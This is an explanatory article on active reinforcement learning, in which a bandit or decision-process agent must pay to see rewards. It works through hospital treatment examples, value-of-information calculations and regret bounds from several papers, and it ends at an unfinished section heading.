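# Active reinforcement learning: how paying to see rewards changes exploration

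## Reinforcement learning in which seeing a reward costs something

Active reinforcement learning (active RL) is reinforcement learning in which an agent must pay a fixed cost to see the reward for an action. Unseen rewards still count towards its total. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem and names three features that separate it from ordinary exploration.

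Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making a sequence of decisions. An agent, which may be a program or a robot, acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it must learn from the rewards of the actions it tries.

### Bandits, decision processes and exploration

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of the same few options, called arms, and receives a reward that varies randomly around that arm's mean. For example, a hospital might have two treatments, A and B, for the same illness. Each patient is a round, each treatment is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. If A works for 60% of patients and B for 80%, the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.8,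 and the gap between B, the best arm, and A is 0.2.

A doctor who knew these figures would give everyone B. Each patient who receives A instead lowers the total reward by 0.2 on average. Regret is the sum of these losses compared with always choosing the best option, so giving A to ten patients leads to a regret of 2.

To find out which treatment is better, the doctor has to use both. If the first patient on A recovers and the first on B doesn't, a doctor who then sticks with the better record may never learn whether B is actually better. Yet each further trial of the treatment that looks worse is probably worse for the patient who receives it. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this exploration-exploitation trade-off a crucial open problem. A crude remedy is to choose the best-looking option most of the time and a random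 one with some small probability. How much exploration makes sense depends on the horizon, the number of rounds in which the agent can still act, because what the agent learns in the last round can't improve any later choice.

A bandit has a single situation, while a Markov decision process has several, called states, and an action affects the next state as well as the reward. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. In the hospital, every patient starts at admission, where the only action is a standard examination, which has a small negative reward because it is mildly unpleasant. The patient then moves to a ward, where the doctor picks A or B. After A, the patient goes home. After B, some patients go home and others spend a night under observation, where the doctor chooses between an early discharge and a longer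 stay.

A state-action is a state together with an action taken in it, such as "on the ward, give B". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as B on the ward and a longer stay for anyone under observation. An episode is one patient's passage through the hospital, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. When a task has no fixed end, researchers usually discount rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1. This keeps the sum finite and gives more weight to early rewards. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

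### The protocol and its objective

So far the doctor has learned every outcome for free. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference in mean outcome is tiny, and it is unclear whether the trial should continue. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but the standard bandit problem does not include the cost of evaluation.

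Active RL supplies one. A step runs as follows:

1. The agent, in some state, chooses an action.
2. It chooses whether to query, which means paying the query cost c to see the reward of that action.
3. The action produces a reward, and this reward enters the total in either case.
4. If the agent queried, it sees the reward and its total falls by c. If it did not, it sees a blank.
5. The agent sees the next state, free of charge.

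Write rₜ for the reward at step t, and let qₜ be 1 if the agent queried at that step and 0 if it did not. The agent tries to maximise

Return = sum over all steps of (rₜ − c·qₜ),

that is, total reward minus c times the number of queries. Schulze and Evans use this plain sum over a fixed horizon, while Krueger and colleagues also allow for discounting, which they apply to rewards and query costs alike. An agent cannot escape a bad outcome by not looking at it. It only loses the chance to learn from it.

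Suppose the hospital values a successful treatment at £10,000, so a £5,000 evaluation costs 0.5 on the reward scale. A successful treatment adds 1 to the total without an evaluation and 0.5 with one. A failed treatment adds nothing without an evaluation and subtracts 0.5 with one.

Regret also includes the cost of queries. For a bandit with n rounds, it is the expected sum of (m − rₜ + c·qₜ), where m is the mean reward of the best arm. Suppose the doctor gives A to five patients and B to five, pays for all ten evaluations, and then gives B to everybody else without evaluating them. The five patients on A contribute 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is the whole regret in the standard problem. The evaluations add 10 × 0.5 = 5, half of which comes from patients on B, because even the best arm causes regret when the agent pays to see its reward.

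Active RL is named by analogy with active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program picks the examples that a person should label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual aim as reducing the cost of labelling, commonly by asking about the examples on which the program's predictions are least certain. Active RL also involves choosing informative queries. For example, if two treatments belong to the same family of drugs, evaluating one gives the agent information about the other. But active learning aims for accurate labels on all the examples, whereas an agent in active RL aims for a high return, so accurate knowledge of a reward is useful to it only where that knowledge could change what it does. The doctors may be very unsure how much patients dislike the examination at admission. An active learner that had to predict every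 reward would pay to find out, but an agent in active RL has no reason to, since every patient has the examination anyway.

### Why rewards cost money

Much reinforcement learning research uses games and simulators, where a program computes the reward at practically no cost. A query cost makes sense for tasks where nobody can write such a program. Krueger and colleagues give the examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation, which people judge by notions such as safety and enjoyment that are hard to put into a formula. A person can instead score the agent's actions as they happen. This avoids scoring situations that never arise, but each score still takes somebody's time. Schulze and Evans add the example of companies that test two versions of a product and pay customers for their opinions.

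Rewards are still expensive to observe. Chemists can generate billions of candidate drug molecules on a computer, but confirming that a single one works and is not toxic takes weeks of laboratory tests and thousands of dollars (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, *Which Rewards Matter?*, 2025). Developers of language models hire specialists to teach and grade them, and recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics and logic problems using the correct answers to only 20% of them, chosen by predicting where a correction would matter most. This worked better than relying on the model's own majority vote for every problem, and it closed much of the gap to training with every correct answer.

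The two studies of selective labelling, by Chaudhari and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, fix a budget of labels in advance and ask how best to use it. Active RL sets no budget but gives each query a cost in the same units as the rewards. The agent therefore has to decide how many queries to make as well as which ones, and this difference affects the mathematics.

### Origin and simplifying assumptions

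David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier presented the problem in 2016 at The Future of Interactive Machine Learning, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in 2020. The short paper, which they call preliminary, contains heuristic algorithms and small experiments. In 2018, Schulze and Evans extended the problem to agents that initially know neither the transition function nor the rewards, and gave a planning algorithm for it.

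Related work came before that. In the TAMER framework of 2009, a human teacher also gives feedback as the agent acts, but typically on an action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues had people rate a robot's grasps, with one score for a whole movement. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong had already used the name "active reinforcement learning" in 2008, for a method in which the agent concentrates on learning the transitions that matter most to the best policy and there is no cost for seeing rewards.

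Krueger and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The agent immediately sees any reward it pays for, and it can query only the reward for its current state and action, not for past or imagined ones. The first is a strong assumption for a hospital, where a treatment's outcome may take months to show. It also requires a human judge who is always on call, which is expensive, and it fails when the agent acts faster than a person can respond.

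The second assumption is easier to defend in some tasks than in others. A doctor at the bedside may notice things that are missing from the agent's record of the patient, so the agent should ask while the patient is there. If the record contains everything that matters, restricting questions to the current patient is artificial, because the agent could also ask about last week's patient or a hypothetical one. The query cost is also constant, and the agent knows it from the start.

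### What a query is worth

The value of information is the expected increase in return from acting on an observation, before subtracting the observation's cost. An agent should make the observation when this value exceeds the cost.

Suppose the doctors know from long use that A works for 60% of patients. B is new, and they think it equally likely that it works for 80% or for 20%. Their estimate for B is therefore 50%, so without further evidence they give everyone A. Suppose they try B on one patient and pay for the evaluation. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the estimate to 68% and a failure lowers it to 32%. The two results are equally likely, and only a success changes the treatment of later patients, each of whom then gains 0.08 on average. With 100 patients still to come, the observation is worth 0.5 × 0.08 × 100 = 4, which is more than the query cost of 0.5. With ten to come, it is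 worth only 0.4, so the doctors should not pay for it.

This sum counts only the value of the next query, which can be misleading. If A worked for 70% of patients, a single success with B would raise the estimate for B to 68%, still below A. No result of one evaluation could change the doctors' choice, so one evaluation on its own has zero value. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to about 76%, and with 100 patients to follow, the plan "try B, and try it again if it works" has a value of 2.2. Its expected cost is just under 1, including the small expected loss to the test patients. An agent that values queries one at a time would never make the first query. Krueger and colleagues point out that one more data point seldom changes which arm looks best, so greedy agents stop querying too early. They regard the long-term value of reward information as the central question of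 active RL, but computing it exactly is impractical even for bandits.

When c = 0, the agent may as well query every time, and the problem is an ordinary bandit or decision process. When c is far larger than every gap between arms, evaluating a test patient costs much more than choosing a poor treatment for them, so the agent's main task is to settle on a good arm after few queries. This problem is known as best-arm identification. If c is higher still, the agent does best never to query and to choose whatever looked best at the outset. Whether c counts as high depends on the return at stake, which grows with the horizon. The same £5,000 was well worth spending with 100 patients to come, but not with ten.

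Krueger and colleagues identified three features of the cases between these limits. In a bandit, an agent should try an arm it believes is worse only if it will query the reward. In a decision process, an agent that knows the transition function can leave some state-actions unqueried because they occur under every policy, as the examination at admission does. An agent can also learn where its actions lead without querying rewards, so it may do best to explore the transitions first and query rewards afterwards.

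## Trying an arm and seeing its reward are separate decisions

In an ordinary bandit, a doctor who gives a patient treatment B also finds out how B did. If seeing the reward carries a query cost, trying B and learning how it did become separate decisions. With K arms, the agent has 2K options in each round, because it can pull each arm with or without a query, and it learns nothing from a pull without one. Krueger and colleagues conclude that an agent in a bandit should explore an arm it believes to be worse only if it will query the reward.

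An agent believes an arm to be worse if the arm's expected reward, given everything the agent has seen, is lower than some other arm's. The rule excludes only blind pulls of an arm the agent believes to be worse. The agent can still pull the arm that looks best, either blind or with a query.

### Why a blind pull of a worse arm never pays

Suppose A has the highest expected reward, m_A, and B has a lower one, m_B. Write V for the most that the agent can expect to earn in all later rounds if its beliefs stay as they are. Write V′ for the most that it can expect to earn in those rounds after seeing a reward from B, averaged over the rewards it might see. Three of its options are then worth:

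- A without a query: m_A + V
- B without a query: m_B + V
- B with a query: m_B − c + V′

The first two differ only in the immediate reward, so a blind pull of B loses m_A − m_B compared with a blind pull of A, however many rounds remain. The queried pull of B can do better than both, because V′ is at least as large as V (an agent can always ignore what it sees). It beats a blind pull of A when

V′ − V > (m_A − m_B) + c.

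The left side is the value of information. The right side is everything the agent gives up to get it, which is the reward it forgoes by pulling B plus the query cost.

The proof assumes that B has a lower expected reward, that the blind pull leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and that it has no other effect on later rounds. If the expected rewards were tied, the blind pull would not reduce the agent's expected reward. Without the last two assumptions, V would not be the same for both arms.

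This argument is about an agent that starts with a prior belief about each arm. In *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) proved a counterpart for algorithms without one. Suppose that, on every bandit problem, an algorithm pulls each worse arm a number of times that grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds T. It must then query each worse arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to ln T. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, this minimum is roughly 2 ln T divided by the square of the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's. Classical bandit theory already had this bound for pulls, but here only queried pulls count toward it.

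Merlis and colleagues also found that an agent has to query the best arm. The classical bounds leave out this arm because pulling it causes no regret. But to establish that A beats B, an agent needs evidence that A's mean is high as well as that B's is low. A number of queries proportional to ln T is enough when a single arm is best, but generally not when two arms tie for best, because the agent can't tell a tie from a very small gap.

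### An example with two arms

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B's reward is also fixed, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 0.9, which has probability 0.3, or 0.3, which has probability 0.7. B's expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so a pull of B earns 0.12 less on average than a pull of A.

A single query of B settles the question. If B pays 0.9, the agent switches to it and gains 0.3 in every later round. This happens with probability 0.3, so the query has an expected value of 0.09 for each round left afterwards. Compared with never querying, the queried pull is worth it when

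0.09 × (rounds left afterwards) > 0.12 + c.

At c = 0, this takes 2 rounds. At c = 0.5 it takes 7, and at c = 2 it takes 24. In that last case, the query reveals that B's reward is 0.3 seven times out of ten, and the agent loses 2.3. The other three times the agent comes out 5.5 ahead, which is just enough to make the average positive.

Without queries, trying B is not worthwhile however long the horizon. A thousand pulls of B lose 120 on average, and the agent learns nothing about B from them.

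### When the premises fail

Suppose a blind pull of B sometimes reveals its reward anyway, as when a nurse happens to mention how a patient on B is doing. If this happens one time in ten, a blind pull of B is worth 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for each later round, which adds up to more than the loss of 0.12 once 14 rounds remain. At c = 2, an agent with 14 to 23 rounds left after the pull should therefore pull B blind, even though a query would be too expensive. An agent that could see its running total could work out every reward by subtraction, so the rule requires the total to stay hidden while the agent is still choosing.

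Free information doesn't have this effect if it arrives whichever arm the agent pulls. Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018), in *Bandits with Side Observations*, studied an ordinary bandit in which the agent occasionally gets one extra free observation. Their simplest algorithm always pulls the arm that looks best and uses the free observations on each arm in turn. It never pulls a worse-looking arm in order to learn, yet its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. These free observations remove a reason to explore, and they give the agent no reason to pull a worse arm blind. The same is true when an agent can pay to see the reward of an arm it did not pull, as in *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), because it can pull one arm and query another.

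The premise that a pull has no other effect is false in most decision processes, because an action also changes the state. A treatment with a lower immediate reward may be the right choice if it leads to a better state, and the agent may choose it without a query. Comparing long-run returns instead of immediate rewards fixes only part of the rule. The agent sees the next state without a query, so it may try an unfamiliar action with a lower expected return, without querying the reward, to learn where the action leads. This is why Krueger and colleagues state the rule only for bandits.

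Correlated rewards, on the other hand, don't change the rule, but they do change which arms are worth querying. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) gives a strong example with eleven arms. Nine give a reward of 1, and a target arm, whose position changes from episode to episode, gives 5. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target. For example, a reward of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. On the first pull, an ordinary arm has an expected reward of 1.4 and the informative arm only 0.55. The agent still learned to pull the informative arm once and then only the target. A standard algorithm did worse because it tried every arm once, even after finding the target.

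Rewards were free to see in that experiment. With a query cost, the agent would have to pay to see the reward from its one pull of the informative arm, since pulling that arm without seeing the result would lose 0.85 on average and teach it nothing. Correlation can also make it unnecessary to try a worse arm. For example, if A and B are related drugs, doctors may learn enough about B by evaluating patients on A.

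### Why optimism, Thompson sampling and random exploration never learn to query

If an agent already knows every mean reward, it learns nothing useful from a query, so taking an action and querying its reward is worse by exactly c than taking the action without querying. Schulze and Evans use this fact to show that three standard ways of exploring fail in active RL.

An optimistic agent adds a bonus to its estimate for each arm, larger for arms it knows less about, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. Thompson sampling draws one possible version of the problem from the agent's current beliefs and does whatever would be best in that version. Both methods work well in an ordinary bandit, because the agent sees the reward of every arm it pulls and so learns which arms are good. But both choose actions by solving a single version of the problem as if it were known. In that version, a query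 subtracts c from the agent's reward and provides no new information, so the agent never makes one.

The two-arm example shows how much damage this does. The optimist assumes that B pays 0.9 and pulls it blind. Since it sees nothing, it has no reason to change its mind, and it pulls B in every round. With Thompson sampling, the agent imagines in 30% of rounds that B pays 0.9, and in those rounds it pulls B blind. Over 100 rounds with c = 0.5, the expected totals are:

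| Strategy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Pull A every time, never query | 60.0 |
| Optimism, never query | 48.0 |
| Thompson sampling, never query | 56.4 |
| Optimism, query every round | 18.8 |
| Query B once, then pull the better arm blind | 68.3 |

Both exploring agents that never query do worse than an agent that doesn't explore at all. The optimistic agent does even worse when forced to query every time, because it learns B's reward in the first round and then spends another 49.5 to see rewards it could have predicted.

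Q-learning with random exploration fails in a slightly different way. A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each option and usually takes the option with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random. It treats "B with a query" and "B without a query" as two options, and the true value of the first is lower by c. As its estimates become more accurate, it avoids queries more consistently. It still makes some queries at random, and one query of B would be enough in the two-arm example. But when rewards are noisy, the agent may need to query the same arm many times, and Schulze and Evans point out that Q-learning fails in such cases.

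One remedy is to keep using optimism to choose the arm but add a separate rule for when to query. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents with a limited number of queries instead of a cost per query. Its algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true mean. It pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, and queries the reward only if that interval is wider than a threshold, which shrinks as the budget grows. In a simple bandit, this amounts to giving each arm an equal share of the budget.

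An agent that follows this scheme can still break Krueger and colleagues' rule by pulling an arm with a lower estimated mean, because the upper end of its interval is higher, and then not querying it. The agent learns nothing from that pull, but the loss is limited because it skips the query only when the interval is narrow.

BuFALU, the algorithm that Merlis and colleagues proposed later the same year, avoids most of this waste by linking the two decisions. In each round it picks a leader, the arm whose interval has the highest lower end, and a rival, the arm with the highest upper end among the rest. If the rival's interval lies entirely below the leader's, or if the possible gain from looking further is below a tolerance, the algorithm pulls the leader without querying its reward. Otherwise it pulls whichever of the two has the wider interval and queries that arm's reward.

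Merlis and colleagues tested BuFALU for 100,000 rounds on a problem with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. It made about 1/150 as many queries as the alternatives, which included the earlier algorithm. Its regret before query costs was about four times as high, but the saving on queries outweighs this when a query costs more than 0.0025, or 0.25% of the best reward. The advantage disappeared when they added a second arm that always gives 1, because BuFALU kept querying to tell the two equal arms apart and made as many queries as the alternatives.

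### Why an agent cannot value one query or one arm at a time

A separate query rule needs an estimate of a query's value, and the simplest estimate assumes that the next query will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, analysed this one-step rule for a closely related problem, in which an agent pays c for each observation, makes as many as it likes, and then permanently chooses one option. That final choice corresponds to all the rounds played without queries at the end of a bandit. The main difference is that in their problem the agent can observe an option without pulling it and accepting its reward.

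Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours another observation, the optimal policy does too. An optimal agent could always observe once more and then choose, so if that plan beats choosing now, choosing now can't be optimal. The only mistake the one-step rule can make is therefore to stop too early, as it does in the earlier case where only two successes in a row could change the doctors' choice.

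In their simulations with 25 options, the rule soon reached a point where no single observation could change the final choice, so making observations cheaper hardly improved its results. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further observations but only of one option at a time, clearly outperformed every other method in the test. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes the same distinction, between a computation's immediate value and the value of the later ones it makes possible, as a theme of research on how programs should choose what to compute.

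Krueger and colleagues could estimate the value of several queries in a row when rewards are normally distributed. They knew of no efficient way to do this when rewards are either success or failure, so they instead used a rough estimate of how many queries it would take to change which arm the agent considers best.

There is at least an easy upper limit on how much an optimal agent will query. Hay and colleagues show that the expected number of observations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, since otherwise the agent would spend more than complete knowledge is worth. The same reasoning applies to a bandit. In the earlier hospital example, where A works for 60% of patients and B for either 80% or 20%, knowing B's true rate would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 successes per patient, or 10 over 100 patients. At c = 0.5, the doctors should therefore expect to pay for at most 20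 evaluations.

Krueger and colleagues argue that another shortcut, valuing each arm separately, cannot be optimal in active RL, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third. John Gittins proved that this shortcut is optimal for ordinary bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards. The agent computes a number for each arm, called an index, from what it knows about that arm alone, and pulls the arm with the highest index.

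They rely on an example by Hay and colleagues with three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent already knows option 3's value, and it can pay 0.2 to learn the exact value of option 1 or of option 2.

If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should look at option 1 first, which gives an expected result of 1.05 after costs, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should look at option 2 first, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with option 1. Discovering that option 2 is worth only 0.25 is more useful in the second case, because the agent can switch to option 3 instead. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so indices computed for each of them alone would give the same order both times.

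The example carries over to active RL if the options become arms that yield these amounts in every round. With 1,000 rounds and a query cost of 200, the proportions are the same as before. The reward the agent gives up in its one or two query rounds is far too small to undo the reversal.

### Querying first, then stopping for good

The optimal number of queries is hard to compute, but Krueger and colleagues observe that an optimal agent in a bandit makes all of them before its first blind pull. The agent learns nothing from a blind pull and has one round fewer in which to use anything it might learn later. If a query wasn't worth its cost before the blind pull, it isn't worth it afterwards.

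Postponing a query never helps. Suppose an agent intends to pull arm A without querying and then follow a plan that includes queries. It could instead start that plan immediately, since the blind pull would teach it nothing, and use the spare round at the end. The query costs are the same either way, but the agent can now spend the spare round on whichever arm looks best after the queries, which on average is at least as good as A. In the two-arm example, each round of delay lowers the expected total reward by 0.09.

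Efroni and colleagues proved that for any policy limited to B reward queries, there is another with the same expected regret that makes all its queries in the first B rounds. Their proof moves each later query, in turn, ahead of the earlier pulls whose rewards the agent did not see.

When rewards are noisy, the number of queries depends on what the agent sees, as in the plan to try B and then try it again if it works. Schulze and Evans consider two arms that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, with c = 0.5. An agent that plans perfectly is certain to query in the first few rounds if there are 30 or 50 in total, but with few enough rounds, it never queries and has to guess.

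The argument needs several conditions, and each of them can fail in practice.

Whether an agent should query depends on how many rounds remain. In the two-arm example with c = 2, an agent that would have 20 rounds left after a query should not make one, but it should if the trial is extended by ten rounds. An agent that doesn't know the horizon has to keep querying, though less and less often, because the number of necessary queries grows with ln T, as Merlis and colleagues showed.

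If the agent knows that the query cost will fall from 2 to 0.5, waiting to query saves 1.5 but loses 0.09 per round. The agent should wait if the fall is at most 16 rounds away and enough rounds remain afterwards to make the query worthwhile.

**No free information.** If someone will reveal B's reward within the next seven rounds, an agent facing a query cost of 0.5 should wait and learn it for free. Free information can also lead an agent that has given up on B to query it again, if the news is encouraging enough to make another query worth the cost.

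Suppose the doctors see each patient's age group before choosing a treatment, and the best treatment differs between groups. Even if they don't need to evaluate a young patient today, they may need to evaluate an old patient tomorrow. Efroni and colleagues show that an agent can do badly if it uses its queries as soon as it can. In their example, an opponent shows the agent one type of case whenever a new query becomes available and another type whenever it has none. The agent never sees a reward for the second type, and over T rounds it loses at least T/4. When the cases arrive at random and the budget doesn't depend on them, querying as early as possible works well.

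If the mean rewards change over time, old observations become less useful and the agent has to query again. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) notes that such problems need fundamentally different algorithms. *Catching a Moving Subspace* (2026) divides time into segments and includes a new round of paid observations in each one, so the agent keeps paying as long as the rewards keep changing.

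## How much more regret paid observation causes

An agent that queries first and then stops has to decide how long to query. If two arms are nearly equal, the agent needs many queries to tell them apart, and each one costs c. As a result, the worst-case regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit.

### Why close arms become expensive

Suppose two arms have a gap Δ, and each reward varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 1. The average of k observed rewards is then typically off by about 1/√k. To find out which arm is better, the agent needs an error smaller than Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² observations. (This argument ignores constants and logarithmic factors.)

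In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, where Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards. Telling the arms apart takes about 1/Δ² pulls of the worse arm, so comparing them adds about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ to the regret. If the agent guesses instead and is wrong, its regret over n pulls is nΔ. As the gap shrinks, the regret from comparing grows and the regret from a wrong guess falls, so the worst gap for the agent is the one at which the two are equal. Setting 1/Δ equal to nΔ gives Δ = 1/√n and a regret of √n.

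In active RL, an observation costs up to c + Δ, so separating the arms costs about (c + Δ)/Δ². When the gap is small, nearly all of this is query cost, and the total is close to c/Δ². Setting c/Δ² equal to nΔ gives

Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), with a regret of nΔ = c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

With 10,000 rounds and c = 1, this is about 464, compared with 100 in the ordinary bandit. The costs at four different gaps are:

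| Gap Δ | Separating the arms, rewards free | Separating the arms, c = 1 | Pulling the worse arm throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 0.0464 | 22 | 486 | 464 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,100 | 100 |

When the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.01, separating them with paid queries would add about a hundred times as much regret as a wrong guess, so the agent should guess. As intuition for the change, Krueger and colleagues note that comparing two close arms in an ordinary bandit adds little regret per round because their rewards are similar, while in active RL each round of comparison adds at least the query cost c, however close the arms are.

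The regret doubles when the query cost c rises eightfold. To halve the average regret per round, an agent needs eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in an ordinary bandit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula applies when c is roughly between 1/√n and n. Below 1/√n, which is 0.01 in this example, the reward given up outweighs the query costs, and the regret grows as √n again. Above n, a single query costs more than the agent could earn in all its rounds, so it should never query.

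### What agents can and cannot achieve

Krueger and colleagues (2016) took the n^(2/3) rate from earlier theory, which did not show how regret depends on c. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues added the factor c^(1/3) in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) and proved that no agent can have lower regret than c^(1/3) n^(2/3), up to a constant factor.

In their proof, each arm is a coin that pays 1 for heads. All the coins are fair except one, chosen at random, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε = (c/n)^(1/3). An agent that makes far fewer than 1/ε² queries sees almost the same results as it would if every coin were fair, so it usually fails to find the better coin, and its regret is on the order of nε. An agent that makes about 1/ε² queries pays c/ε² for them. Both amounts are on the order of c^(1/3) n^(2/3). The proof needs more than six coins, but *The Price of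 Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for two or more arms.

A simple strategy achieves this rate. The agent runs a standard bandit algorithm, queries in each of the first q rounds, and never queries again. If the algorithm's regret after q rounds is at most √q, it loses at most 1/√q per round on average, and the total regret is at most about cq + n/√q. This bound is smallest when q = (n/2c)^(2/3), which is 292 queries for n = 10,000 and c = 1. The bound is then 877, the same order of magnitude as 464. However, the agent makes 292 queries even when the gap is large and far fewer would be enough.

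Tucker and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Worth-it-Width, that adapts to what it observes. It stops querying when its confidence intervals show which arm is better, or when the largest plausible gap is so small that a wrong choice would add less regret than further queries. The threshold for this gap is (c/n)^(1/3) times a logarithmic factor. When they removed the second stopping condition, the algorithm did about as well as before for large gaps but much worse for small ones, as the derivation suggests.

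Regret also grows with the number of arms. Efroni and colleagues proved that if an agent makes at most q queries on average, and q is at least K, there is a K-armed bandit on which it loses at least n√(K/q)/140 in reward. More queries reduce this loss but cost c each. Balancing the two optimally gives regret on the order of (cK)^(1/3) n^(2/3), so eight times as many arms doubles the regret. Schur and colleagues' algorithm achieves this dependence on K, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas Tucker and colleagues' bound for Worth-it-Width grows in proportion to K.

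Schur and colleagues also allow each arm to have its own query cost. For independent arms, the sum of the costs replaces cK. For correlated arms, the regret can be much lower, because the agent can learn about an expensive arm by querying cheaper ones. In one of their experiments, their algorithm's regret barely changed as the highest query cost rose, while the regret of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms increased.

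The n^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, in which the gap can be as awkward as possible for the given horizon. On a fixed problem with a single best arm, a good algorithm's regret grows only with ln n, whether or not queries cost anything. Schur and colleagues proved that for independent arms with normally distributed rewards, the lowest achievable regret is proportional to ln n times the sum of

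- (Δ + c)/Δ² for each worse arm, where Δ is that arm's gap
- c/Δ² for the best arm, where Δ is the gap to the runner-up.

In the hospital example, where the two arms have a gap of 0.2 and a query costs 0.5, these terms are 17.5 and 12.5, which add up to 30. If queries were free, the first term would be 1/Δ = 5 and the second would be zero, so the sum would be 5.

### The four classes of partial monitoring

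The n^(2/3) rate comes from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers decision problems where an agent may not see its own reward. Each action produces a reward and a separate feedback signal, and the agent sees only the signal. A bandit with K arms and a query cost is one such problem. It has 2K actions, because the agent can pull each arm with or without querying, and the signal is either the reward or a blank.

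Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, describe a classification theorem for these problems. The best achievable worst-case regret always falls into one of four classes, with nothing in between:

| Class | Worst-case regret | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | The doctors already know which treatment is best |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | The doctors see every outcome for free |
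| Hard | n^(2/3) | The doctors must pay to see an outcome |
| Hopeless | n | The doctors can never see an outcome |

In an easy problem, an agent can learn about the arms that might be best by pulling them. In active RL, the agent learns only from queries, so it has to take actions that it knows are not optimal.

Any positive query cost c puts the problem in the hard class, because the classification is based on how regret grows with n when c is fixed. Krueger and colleagues point out that partial-monitoring algorithms are designed for the best growth rate and don't account for the size of c. This is a serious omission when an agent has a limited number of rounds. By the formula above, the worst-case regret is about 17 times as high at c = 50 as at c = 0.01.

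### How often each arm needs a query

Merlis and colleagues studied how many queries an agent needs on a fixed problem. They count queries separately from lost reward, but multiplying the number of queries by the query cost c gives the regret from querying. An agent that queries in all n rounds adds cn to its regret, and this amount grows linearly with n however small c is.

When rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the agent must query each worse arm at least about 2 ln n/Δ² times, as stated earlier. If there is a single best arm, the agent must also query that arm at least about 2 ln n/Δ² times, where Δ is now its gap to the runner-up.

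Besides meeting the separate minimum for each arm, the agent must query each worse arm and the best arm a combined total of at least 8 ln n/Δ² times. If it knew the best arm's mean exactly, it would only have to show that the other arm's mean is lower. Since it has to estimate both, it must show that one mean lies above a dividing line and the other below it. If the line is halfway between them, the agent must estimate each mean to within Δ/2, and halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the separate minimums are about 74 queries per arm, but the two arms together need about 295.

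If two arms, A and B, tie for best, no fixed multiple of ln n queries is enough. The agent has to allow for B's mean being higher by 0.01, and finding that out would take at least 20,000 ln n queries. If B's mean might be higher by only 0.001, the minimum rises to 2,000,000 ln n. There is always a smaller gap to rule out, so the agent has to query at least one of the tied arms more than logarithmically often.

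An agent in an ordinary bandit can't recognise a tie either, but it can keep pulling both arms without losing any reward, and it observes the result of each pull for free. Classical regret bounds count only pulls of worse arms, so ties don't change them. With a query cost, the agent pays c for each observation it uses to compare the tied arms.

An agent can avoid this expense if it knows that every suboptimal arm is worse than the best by at least ε. It can then treat any smaller difference as a tie, and on the order of K ln n/ε² queries are enough. If the agent doesn't know such an ε, fixing a logarithmic number of queries in advance is risky, even if only one arm is best. Merlis and colleagues show that if the gap Δ is too small for the chosen number of queries, regret can grow exponentially with 1/Δ².

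### Paying to see any arm

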